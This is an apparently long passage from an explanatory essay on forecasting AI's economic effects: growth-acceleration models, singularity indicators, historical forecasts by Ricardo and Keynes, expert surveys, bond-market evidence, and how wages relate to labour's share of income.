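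*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, offers a reason why growth stopped accelerating. In the most plausible models, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so growth accelerates only while extra output leads to extra people, who then find more ideas. Extra output stopped having this effect when richer families began to have fewer children. If an economy could build its own workers and researchers, extra output would again produce more of them. This is a good reason to think that *b* could rise above zero again, but it does not show by how much.

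### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks whether an approaching singularity would show up in economic statistics. He defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, a rate that doubles output in just under four years.

Nordhaus's model combines labour with "information capital", meaning computers and software, which improves quickly. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If it is below one, cheap computing is not much use without more of the scarce input. Computing then takes a shrinking share of costs, and further progress in it eventually stops mattering. If the elasticity is above one, firms keep shifting towards the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates because computers help to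 make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation stayed constant.

Nordhaus used this model to derive six signs to look for in American data. Four were absent or ambiguous. The other two, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital, were present but weak. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The actual share was about 40% and had been rising by roughly half a percentage point a year since 2000, so at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

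The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the exercise every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of his signs, drops three, and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: close to one | Dropped: hard to estimate promptly |
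| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Kept: neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive: 80% around 2100 | Kept: strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio was falling slowly | Dropped: could go either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Positive: over a century away | Kept as three measures: two mild, one strong |
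| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular estimates |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in the May data, the tracker put seven indicators in the neutral category, three in the mild one and two in the strong one. In July the counts were six, four and two, and the group saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation.

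A long, steady rise can count as "strong" evidence even if nothing has changed recently, because the researchers compare each indicator's latest figures with the range they would expect if its trend had gone flat in 2010. The two indicators in the "strong" category are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and both were rising long before modern AI.

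Productivity is more disputed. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in February that a productivity "liftoff" had begun after growth doubled in 2025. Yet in July his lab's tracker showed no break from recent levels. Both could be right if 2025 was just one of the good years that economies sometimes have anyway.

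Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting a gradual acceleration in growth than at dating a sudden one. His straight-line projections are an awkward way to estimate when growth will take off, because the quantities he projects should speed up if his model is right. And if AI has to cross some threshold of ability before it can replace most workers, the national accounts could look ordinary until shortly before it does.

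### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that threshold has been crossed. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that this AI could also control robots well enough to do physical work, because machines with good hands have existed for decades and mainly lacked a competent operator. He assumes no other new technology and no superhuman intelligence.

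A second factory is of little use today if nobody is available to staff it. That is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Robots would remove this limit. A robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Factories could then make both robots and the machines for more factories.

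Binder uses input-output tables to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. In these tables, the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy that makes all its own inputs can expand. In the simplest case, a set of machines produces everything needed for a second set within a year, including the steel, the electricity and the robots. If no output goes to consumers, there are two sets after one year and four after two. Binder applies this calculation to all 402 industries together and finds that output doubles roughly every year.

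The result holds under some less favourable assumptions. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive barely changes it, because they are a small part of output. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months, and without fossil fuels it would take closer to two years. All these figures refer to physical output, such as steel and machinery. Binder does not convert them into GDP because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful.

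After AGI arrived, robots and automated factories would still have to be built before yearly doubling began. In Binder's model of the build-out, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If generation then doubled every year, it would double six times in the first decade. That is 64-fold growth, about as much as 140 years of growth at 3% a year.

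Binder's estimate shows that fast growth alone does not make forecasting impossible, since he uses accounts from 2017 to describe an economy growing at an unprecedented rate. But he expects his assumption of unchanged technology to fail within a few doublings of the economy, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would be inventing new technology. Those doublings would take a few years in Binder's economy, compared with most of a lifetime at today's growth rates.

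The estimate depends on a kind of AI that Binder thinks is not close yet, and on machines doing nearly everything. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. This is too optimistic if the remaining task takes years to learn.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, argue that AI would speed up technological progress. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In March 2025 they estimated that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing capacity for running it grew about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. If AI's research effort equalled humanity's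 one year and the trends continued, their combined effort would be about 13 times as large the next year. They conclude that a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than a decade.

The inference from effort to progress is the weaker step in the argument. If ideas are getting harder to find, 13 times the effort brings less than 13 times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

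"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates faster change by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in 1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. More than the dates would change, because people would not think ten times faster. The paper compares this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

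The same problem would affect forecasters. At 3% growth, an office that publishes statistics annually produces about 23 sets of figures in the time output takes to double, but if output doubled every year it would produce only one. Binder's tables take so long to compile that the latest detailed set was nine years old when he used it. With output doubling every year, a set that old would describe an economy 1/512 the size of the current one.

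### Reasons to expect slower change

In the 1998 exchange, Max More doubted that everything would change at once and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superhuman mind would need money, physical equipment and other people's cooperation. Computers had been common in business for decades before companies reorganised around them and productivity began to improve. Robin Hanson added that a one-off gain in intelligence might raise output only once. If design makes up a tenth of a product's cost and AI makes design 90% cheaper, the product becomes 9% cheaper, but this doesn't make costs fall by another 9% the following year.

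The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed More's point into a general account of AI as a "normal technology", though one they compare in importance to the industrial revolution. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and that the later stages go only as fast as organisations can change. A hospital might have software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still need years to settle who is liable for mistakes, connect the software to its records and retrain its staff.

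In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) says he thinks the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Surveys give this view some support, though less than they first seem to. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only a net 4% of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years. But that figure leaves out firms that already use AI and will use more of it. The lab's research note reports that firms expect to expand nearly every application except text generation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks but describes the evidence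 for whole economies as "early and mixed".

Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion, and he thinks a few years' delay is minor when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars, because cars needed roads, while employers can give AI workers tasks without first building similar infrastructure. Regulation might slow adoption in one country, but another would be tempted to allow AI workers for the profits.

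This reply is reasonable about the end state, but the delay matters a great deal during the transition, because a clerk whose employer takes 15 years to automate may retire first. Binder and Narayanan also disagree less about consequences than their titles suggest. Binder's calculation assumes machines that can replace workers almost everywhere, while Narayanan mostly describes the years before such machines exist and allows that a break could follow.

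### What would count as evidence

Today's ordinary growth figures cannot refute Binder's forecast, which is about what happens after AGI, but they do count against anyone who thinks the explosion has already begun. Once machines can do most cognitive work, the two views predict different things. In Binder's scenario, electricity generation would soon be growing by about 19% a year, and robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Machinery and construction would become more expensive at first, as investors outbid other buyers.

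One of the Stanford indicators gives direct evidence on whether machines can copy themselves without human help. It traces a dollar spent on a product back through the whole supply chain and measures how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If machines made electronics from mine to shop with no human labour, the whole dollar would go to capital. Capital's share for electronics is currently flat or falling slightly, which is evidence against any self-copying industry so far.

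The slow-adoption view would gain support if firms took many years to use systems that could clearly do the work, even where the savings were large and the law allowed it. It would lose support if the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for shrank with each generation of AI, or if new firms built around AI quickly displaced older ones that were slow to change.

Investment shows what some well-informed people expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the planned increase is consistent with a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The firms could be wrong, and they risk bankruptcy if profits do not keep up, as Wachter and Wachter note.

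### Whether the horizon moves

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that people should talk about a "concept horizon" instead of a singularity. A horizon moves with the observer. He suggested that for most people the future was already as confusing as it would ever be. He also distrusted forecasts that extend whichever quantity is growing fastest. People had done this with population, then energy use, then space travel, moving on to something else each time growth slowed.

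Sam Altman describes a similar experience from inside the AI industry in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He writes that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve, and that new abilities astonish people and then become routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with Kurzweil's idea of an unmistakable break and points out that, on Altman's view, each new ability could count as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

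Suppose a forecaster can see two doublings ahead. With steady growth of 3%, she can always see about 46 years ahead, so her horizon moves forward by a year every year. With *b* = 1 in the growth equation, she can see 25 years ahead at the start, but only a little over six years ahead when she gets to year 25. Her horizon has moved from year 25 to year 31, but it will never get past year 33. The distance she can see shrinks gradually, without any sudden break in the growth curve.

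Altman calls the curve exponential, which suggests the first case. But he also expects progress to keep accelerating, and considers that a decade's research might be done in a year or a month, which sounds more like the second. People may well get used to each new machine, as he predicts, but that does not help them with decisions whose benefits take a fixed number of years to arrive. In the second case, a student starting seven years of medical training could forecast as far as the end of it until about year 24, but someone taking out a 25-year mortgage could do so only at the very start.

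## How forecasts about machines and work have fared

For two centuries, economists have predicted what machines will do to work, so we can compare some of their forecasts with what happened. None of them had to allow for machines cleverer than people, but they faced a milder version of the same problem, because the economies they were forecasting would have many goods and jobs that did not exist yet.

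### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, at first thought that machinery benefited everyone by making goods cheaper. In a chapter he added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he wrote that he had changed his mind, and that the common belief among workers that machinery harmed them was sound economics rather than prejudice.

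His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 goes on supporting workers for a year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left to support workers the following year. He is as rich as before but can employ fewer than half as many people.

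Ricardo's argument was more careful than most retellings of it. He supposed that the machine was introduced suddenly only to make the principle clear, and he expected investors to pay for most machines out of new savings. He thought demand for labour would keep growing as capital grew, though more slowly than capital did.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs he saw around him. Yet in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is higher than at any time except around 2000. Imas says Ricardo did not foresee that as machine-made goods became cheaper, people would spend much of the money they saved on services, which still needed workers.

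Ricardo understood part of this mechanism. In the same chapter, he points out that a landlord who spends his income on servants employs more people than one who spends it on fine clothes. He did not predict that ordinary families would shift their spending towards services, and Imas concedes that this was not obvious, since they could have bought more machine-made goods instead. British wages also lagged behind output for about two decades after Ricardo wrote, so he may have been more accurate about his own generation than about later ones.

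### Keynes on his grandchildren

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", published in 1930 as the Depression set in, John Maynard Keynes attributed the unemployment of the time to "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times as high by 2030, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He thought so little necessary work would remain that people might share it out in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week, largely to keep themselves occupied.

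Keynes did well on living standards. He forecast that they would rise between fourfold and eightfold in a century, which takes growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. According to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, output per person had already risen about fivefold in the United States and more than fourfold in Britain by 2008, despite a world war and a growing population. But British full-time employees, who worked about 47 hours a week around 1930, still work about 37, far more than the 15 Keynes forecast.

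Keynes distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from the desire to be better off than their neighbours. He accepted that this desire might have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy the other needs fairly soon and then prefer leisure. If output per hour rose fivefold, someone who worked 47 hours a week in 1930 could work 15 and still buy 1.6 times as much. Most people chose to keep working and buy far more, including things that nobody could buy in 1930, such as antibiotics and mobile phones. But they did take some of the gain as leisure that weekly hours don't measure, by starting work later in life and retiring for longer.

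His successful forecast mostly required growth to continue at its existing rate, which it did, but the unsuccessful one depended on knowing what people would want when they were much richer.

### The Mongolian economist

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, told Patel about an imaginary economist in Mongolia in about 1400 who wonders what extensive automation would do. The economist sees that machines might provide transport, food and shelter, but that people will still want a human singer. If he assumes that the goods on sale will never change, he will conclude that everybody will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they can use, and will spend nearly all their money on singers.

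As people grew richer, they found new things to buy, and the share they spent on singers stayed negligible. The economist's mistake was to assume that the list of goods wouldn't change. Trammell's main forecast is that the same will happen again, with new machine-made goods taking most of people's spending, though he says it could go either way. Imas gives more weight to the possibility that people will pay to keep a human involved.

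Ricardo and Keynes also underestimated how far spending would shift to other things, but they expected too little demand for human work, while the imaginary economist expected too much. So even if we know that new goods will appear, whether labour keeps its value depends on whether people are needed to make them.

Patel noticed a related mistake in his own thinking. He found it hard to imagine a world with trillions of robots in which people spent less on the robots than on one another. But the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, and the economist Chad Jones has found that computing takes a falling share of spending. That trend may be reversing. Patel says that an H100, a type of AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips now exist, because more capable AI models have made computing more useful. A forecaster could correctly predict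 the number of machines and still be badly wrong about the share of income people would spend on them.

### How accuracy falls with time

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to how well people forecast, because anyone can pick only the successes or only the failures. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, looked for a fairer sample of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found most of them hard to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without explaining what would count as one. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and researchers usually had no simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to compare the forecasts with.

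The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from politics. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that Tetlock, a psychologist, had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

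The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. As a tougher comparison, they scored a rule that gave every country a probability equal to the average frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

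| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: average-frequency rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-frequency rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but at different rates. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error after 25 years was still only half the rule's. On borders, expertise made no difference, and the forecasters' lead over the rule shrank from a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. Long-range forecasting is evidently possible on some subjects, though expertise does not guarantee it.

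These numbers are limited evidence, for three reasons. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success rests on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, so that the forecasters would have a chance of succeeding. World output only roughly doubled over the 25 years, so we can learn little from the study about forecasting several doublings ahead.

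In 1997 the study's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. No attack came, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. People who think a disaster unlikely will look well informed until it happens, and so will economists who think an economic upheaval unlikely.

### What economists expect now

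*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the most detailed on AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

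Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each as the best match for AI's abilities at that time. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does research on its own, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow.

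They then forecast the economy, first based on everything they believed and then assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in turn. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050, both those based on their own beliefs and those assuming rapid progress.

| United States | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of output (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
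| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid case, but that figure excludes people who have given up looking for work. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in that case. The economists expected growth of 3.5%, which would be high by recent standards but below the American average for 1951 to 1973. The AI specialists expected growth of 5.3%.

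The forecasts vary widely around these medians. When the researchers combined the economists' full ranges for the rapid case, they got about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force by 2050. In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the economists Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh use the survey to show how little experts agree. They complain that hardly anyone has a strong reason to work out which occupations will shrink, when, and what will happen to pay in them. Students choosing a course and governments planning retraining would most like to know this.

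### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, thinks the rapid-case forecasts are much too low. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He then imagines 100 million such workers, with the number doubling every year. In a standard model where labour earns two-thirds of income, doubling the amount of labour raises output by 59% even if there is no new capital. (Cunningham says a third, which is less than his formula gives.)

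Many of the surveyed economists expected adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity and personal computers. Cunningham replies that slow adoption would not hold growth down for long. Suppose the economy's potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap between them each year, so slowly that half of a fixed gap would remain after 20 years. Actual output would grow by 3.5% in the first year, but after five years it would be nearly three times its starting level because the gap would have grown so large. The calculation is sound if potential output doubles every year, which requires machines that can do everything.

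Cunningham isn't sure how much of the dispute comes from people using "AGI" differently. Economists who expect modest effects often assume that some essential task will still need a person, which by his definition means AGI has not arrived. If one economist means software that can do any desk job and another includes robots that can repair a boiler, they may give very different forecasts for plumbers' wages without disagreeing about economics.

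The economists in the survey disagreed more about the effects of AI progress than about the chance of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attributed 0.3% of the total spread in forecasts for growth in 2030 to disagreement about how likely rapid progress was, and 16% to disagreement about growth at a given level of progress. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 0.2% and 40%. These results seem to contradict Cunningham's conclusion, in an earlier essay, that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become.

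However, the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Respondents forecasting 2050 had to imagine another 20 years of progress, and any disagreement about that progress would look like disagreement about economics. The blogger Bayesian Investor expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, but suspected that the institute did not intend this reading of the scenarios. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different AI abilities for the same scenario, but think the effect was small because the written explanations were broadly consistent.

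Definitions probably explain much of the disagreement about 2050, but not all of it. A scenario in which machines beat people at most physical and cognitive tasks is close to Cunningham's, yet the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% in the years to 2030. Some economists may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Others have substantive reasons for expecting modest growth, such as shortages of energy and chips, political unrest and an ageing population.

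### Asset prices as forecasts

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists look for forecasts in market prices. The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is the most useful of these. In a simple textbook model,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the expected growth in what people consume, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 20% gives 21%. A yearly risk of human extinction also raises the rate, because there is less point in saving for a future you may not see.

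Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors could not be expecting transformative AI soon, whether wonderful or fatal, because either expectation would raise long-term real interest rates, and real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi looked at American bonds around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, which on the same reasoning suggests that the releases made investors expect less growth or less danger.

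Share prices are harder to interpret. A company that will pay £5 a year for ever is worth £100 if investors require a return of 5%. If AI doubles the payment to £10 but raises the required return to 15%, the company is worth only £67. Chow and colleagues therefore warn against using share prices to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

The bond evidence is also weaker than it appears. It comes from 2023 and 2024, before AI could do much of what it does now. Bond prices combine traders' opinions, and many traders may never have considered how AI would affect interest rates in 2050. Even if traders were perfectly informed, bond prices would reveal little about work, because very fast growth could raise interest rates whether the gains went to workers or to the owners of machines.

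### Alternatives to a single forecast

Combining many people's estimates partly cancels out their individual errors. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, this helped most with forecasts 25 years ahead. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines forecasts of American employment. Its median forecast is that total employment will be up 1% by 2027, but down 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares. If Mongolian economists had all used the same list of goods, they would still have predicted an economy of singers, no matter how many of their forecasts were averaged.

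Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh would prefer prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the official count of bookkeepers falls below some level by 2031. If it sells for 30 cents, traders are giving that outcome roughly a 30% chance. The American government publishes employment and pay for about 830 occupations, so contracts could cover many kinds of work. Traders would lose their own money if they were wrong, unlike the economists in the survey, whom the institute paid by the hour.

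But few people want to trade such contracts, which makes their prices unreliable. Empiricrafting proposes that AI companies and donors pay to get the markets started. Long contracts are especially unattractive because they tie up money. If savers can earn 4% elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today. The contracts also couldn't show how many jobs AI had destroyed, because official statistics count bookkeepers but don't record why their number changes.

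Another method is to map the possible futures rather than pick the most likely one. In the 1998 exchange on Vinge's ideas, Mitchell Porter suggested collecting every singularity scenario, listing the questions on which they differ, and making each question one axis of a grid. Each combination of answers then has its own cell, and an empty cell is a future that nobody has thought through. This guards against forgetting a possibility, but the number of cells grows very quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions. The grid also doesn't show which futures are likely, and it leaves out any question that nobody thought to ask.

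Imas told Patel that economists should start from an outcome and work backwards to what could have caused it. If labour's share of income fell to zero, one explanation is that machines kept producing new goods that people wanted, while people thought of few new things to want from one another. If the share stayed the same, perhaps patients were happy for machines to do most of a doctor's work but would pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis. Each explanation depends on something economists could measure, such as how much extra patients would pay, but Imas thinks they have hardly any of the data they need.

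This makes it easier to notice which future is arriving, but it does not show how probable each one is, and a resourceful economist can invent a plausible history for almost any outcome. Patel also pointed out, and Imas accepted, that researchers can ask patients today what they would pay to see a human doctor but cannot measure demand for a drug that no one has invented yet.

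## Jobs, wages and labour's share: three ways labour can keep or lose value

Imas imagines two outcomes, one in which labour's share of income falls to zero and one in which it never changes. Both concern how income is divided between workers and owners. Someone worried about AI may care more about whether she will have a job or what her pay will buy. Employment, real wages and labour's share can move in different directions, and in the United States they recently have.

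Employment is the number of people with paid work, usually expressed as a share of a group such as all adults. Imas pointed out when discussing Ricardo that American workers are doing well by this measure. But official surveys count anyone who did an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, so employment could stay high while people moved into worse jobs with fewer hours.

The real wage is what an hour of work buys. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), hourly pay, including benefits, in American businesses outside farming rose 3.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Consumer prices rose slightly faster, so real pay fell 0.1%.

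The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets such as land, machines and companies. The bureau put the labour share for the same businesses at 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Output per hour had risen by 2.2% over the year, while real pay had not changed.

Workers also have some power because employers and governments need them. Wage statistics don't measure this power, and workers could lose it even if their pay kept rising.

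### How much output has to grow

A simple identity connects wages to the labour share:

total wages = labour share × output

Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share by definition, whatever machines can do. Suppose output is 100 and workers get 60% of it, and automation then cuts their share to 5%. Output has to grow twelvefold, to 1,200, for total wages to stay at 60. If output grows twentyfold, total wages rise by two thirds, to 100. If it grows only fivefold, they fall by more than half, to 25.

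The result therefore depends on how fast the share falls. Growth of 5.1% a year would keep total wages where they were if the fall took 50 years, but growth would have to average 28% a year if it took ten. No large economy has come close to that rate, although Binder's self-copying economy, doubling every year, would grow twelvefold in less than four years.

Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that in every standard model of growth, sufficiently advanced automation pushes the labour share towards zero. Total wages still rise if output grows faster than the share shrinks, and stay constant if the share halves each time output doubles.

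Total wages don't show how much people work. If total wages rose by two thirds while people worked a tenth of the hours, hourly pay would be nearly 17 times as high. This would be a good outcome if everyone worked half a day a week, but a very bad one if nine in ten workers had no job.

Prices matter too. When output grows twentyfold in the example, income from assets rises from 40 to 1,900, or 47.5-fold, while wages rise by two thirds. Workers could buy more of whatever machines make cheaply, but they would be bidding against much richer owners for a house near the city centre. The full identity for an hour's pay includes a term for prices:

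real hourly pay = labour share × output per hour × (price of output ÷ consumer prices)

All three terms affected real hourly pay in American business between 2017 and mid-2026, according to the bureau's figures. Output per hour rose by 20.2%. The labour share fell by about 6.4%, and consumer prices rose a little faster than the prices of what businesses produced, which reduced real hourly pay by another 2.7%. Multiplying 1.202 by 0.936 and 0.973 gives 1.095, so real hourly pay rose by 9.5%, less than half as much as output per hour.

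### How a smaller share can raise pay

The worked example treats the labour share and output as separate numbers, but automation changes both. The MIT economist David Autor and B. N. Kausik argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that the labour share in rich countries is high enough for further automation to raise average pay while reducing that share.

Their model is a family of production functions, one for each possible labour share. Each function gives the output that an economy gets from its capital and labour, and doubling both inputs always doubles output. Output per hour therefore depends only on the labour share, *λ*, and the amount of capital per hour of work, *k*. In the simplest version, with technology otherwise fixed, hourly pay is

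*w* = *λk*<sup>1−*λ*</sup>

A lower *λ* reduces pay directly, because workers get a smaller share of output. But it also means machines do more of the work, which raises output if machines are plentiful. In this version, once *k* is above about 2.7, pay is highest when *λ* equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of *k*.

| Capital per hour of work | Pay if labour share is 60% | Pay if 20% | Pay if 5% | Share that maximises pay |
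|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 50.2 | 35.4 | 14% |

With 10 units of capital per hour of work, cutting labour's share from 60% to 20% lowers pay. With 100 units, the same cut doubles pay, but a further cut to 5% returns it almost to its original level. Autor and Kausik prove that in the general case the share that maximises pay depends only on capital per hour of work.

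They then fitted a more flexible version to US data for 1954 to 2019 and to data from Japan and ten European countries from 1995 onwards. They estimate that the labour share was above the level that maximises pay in all twelve countries, and that in the United States a 1% fall in the share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises average pay by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages over the period to the falling share, and most of the rest to better technology and more capital per worker. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly on average, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

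The estimates assume competitive markets in which new technology or extra capital drives labour's share down. Autor and Kausik accept that if the share falls because dominant firms use their market power, workers get a smaller share without the gain in output, and pay should fall. Economists disagree about how much of the American decline is due to market power.

The estimates also depend on an assumption about units. In the formula, handing work to machines leaves output unchanged when *k* is 1. Autor and Kausik measure American capital in dollars per hour worked, so in effect they assume that this break-even point is one dollar of capital per hour. In an economy with $200 of capital per hour and a labour share of 60%, the simple formula implies that a 1% fall in the share raises pay by about 2.2%. But if the break-even point were $100, *k* would be 2, and the same fall would lower pay by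 about 0.6%. In that case, the conclusion that today's labour shares are too high would fail, although the theorem would still hold.

The paper is a weak guide to full automation, because labour shares of around 5% lie far outside its data. Its model implies that pay falls to zero if the labour share does, however much capital there is. If the share stays above zero, the effect on pay depends on whether capital per worker grows fast enough to make up for the shrinking share. We cannot infer from past data whether it would if machines could do everything.

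### The falling American share

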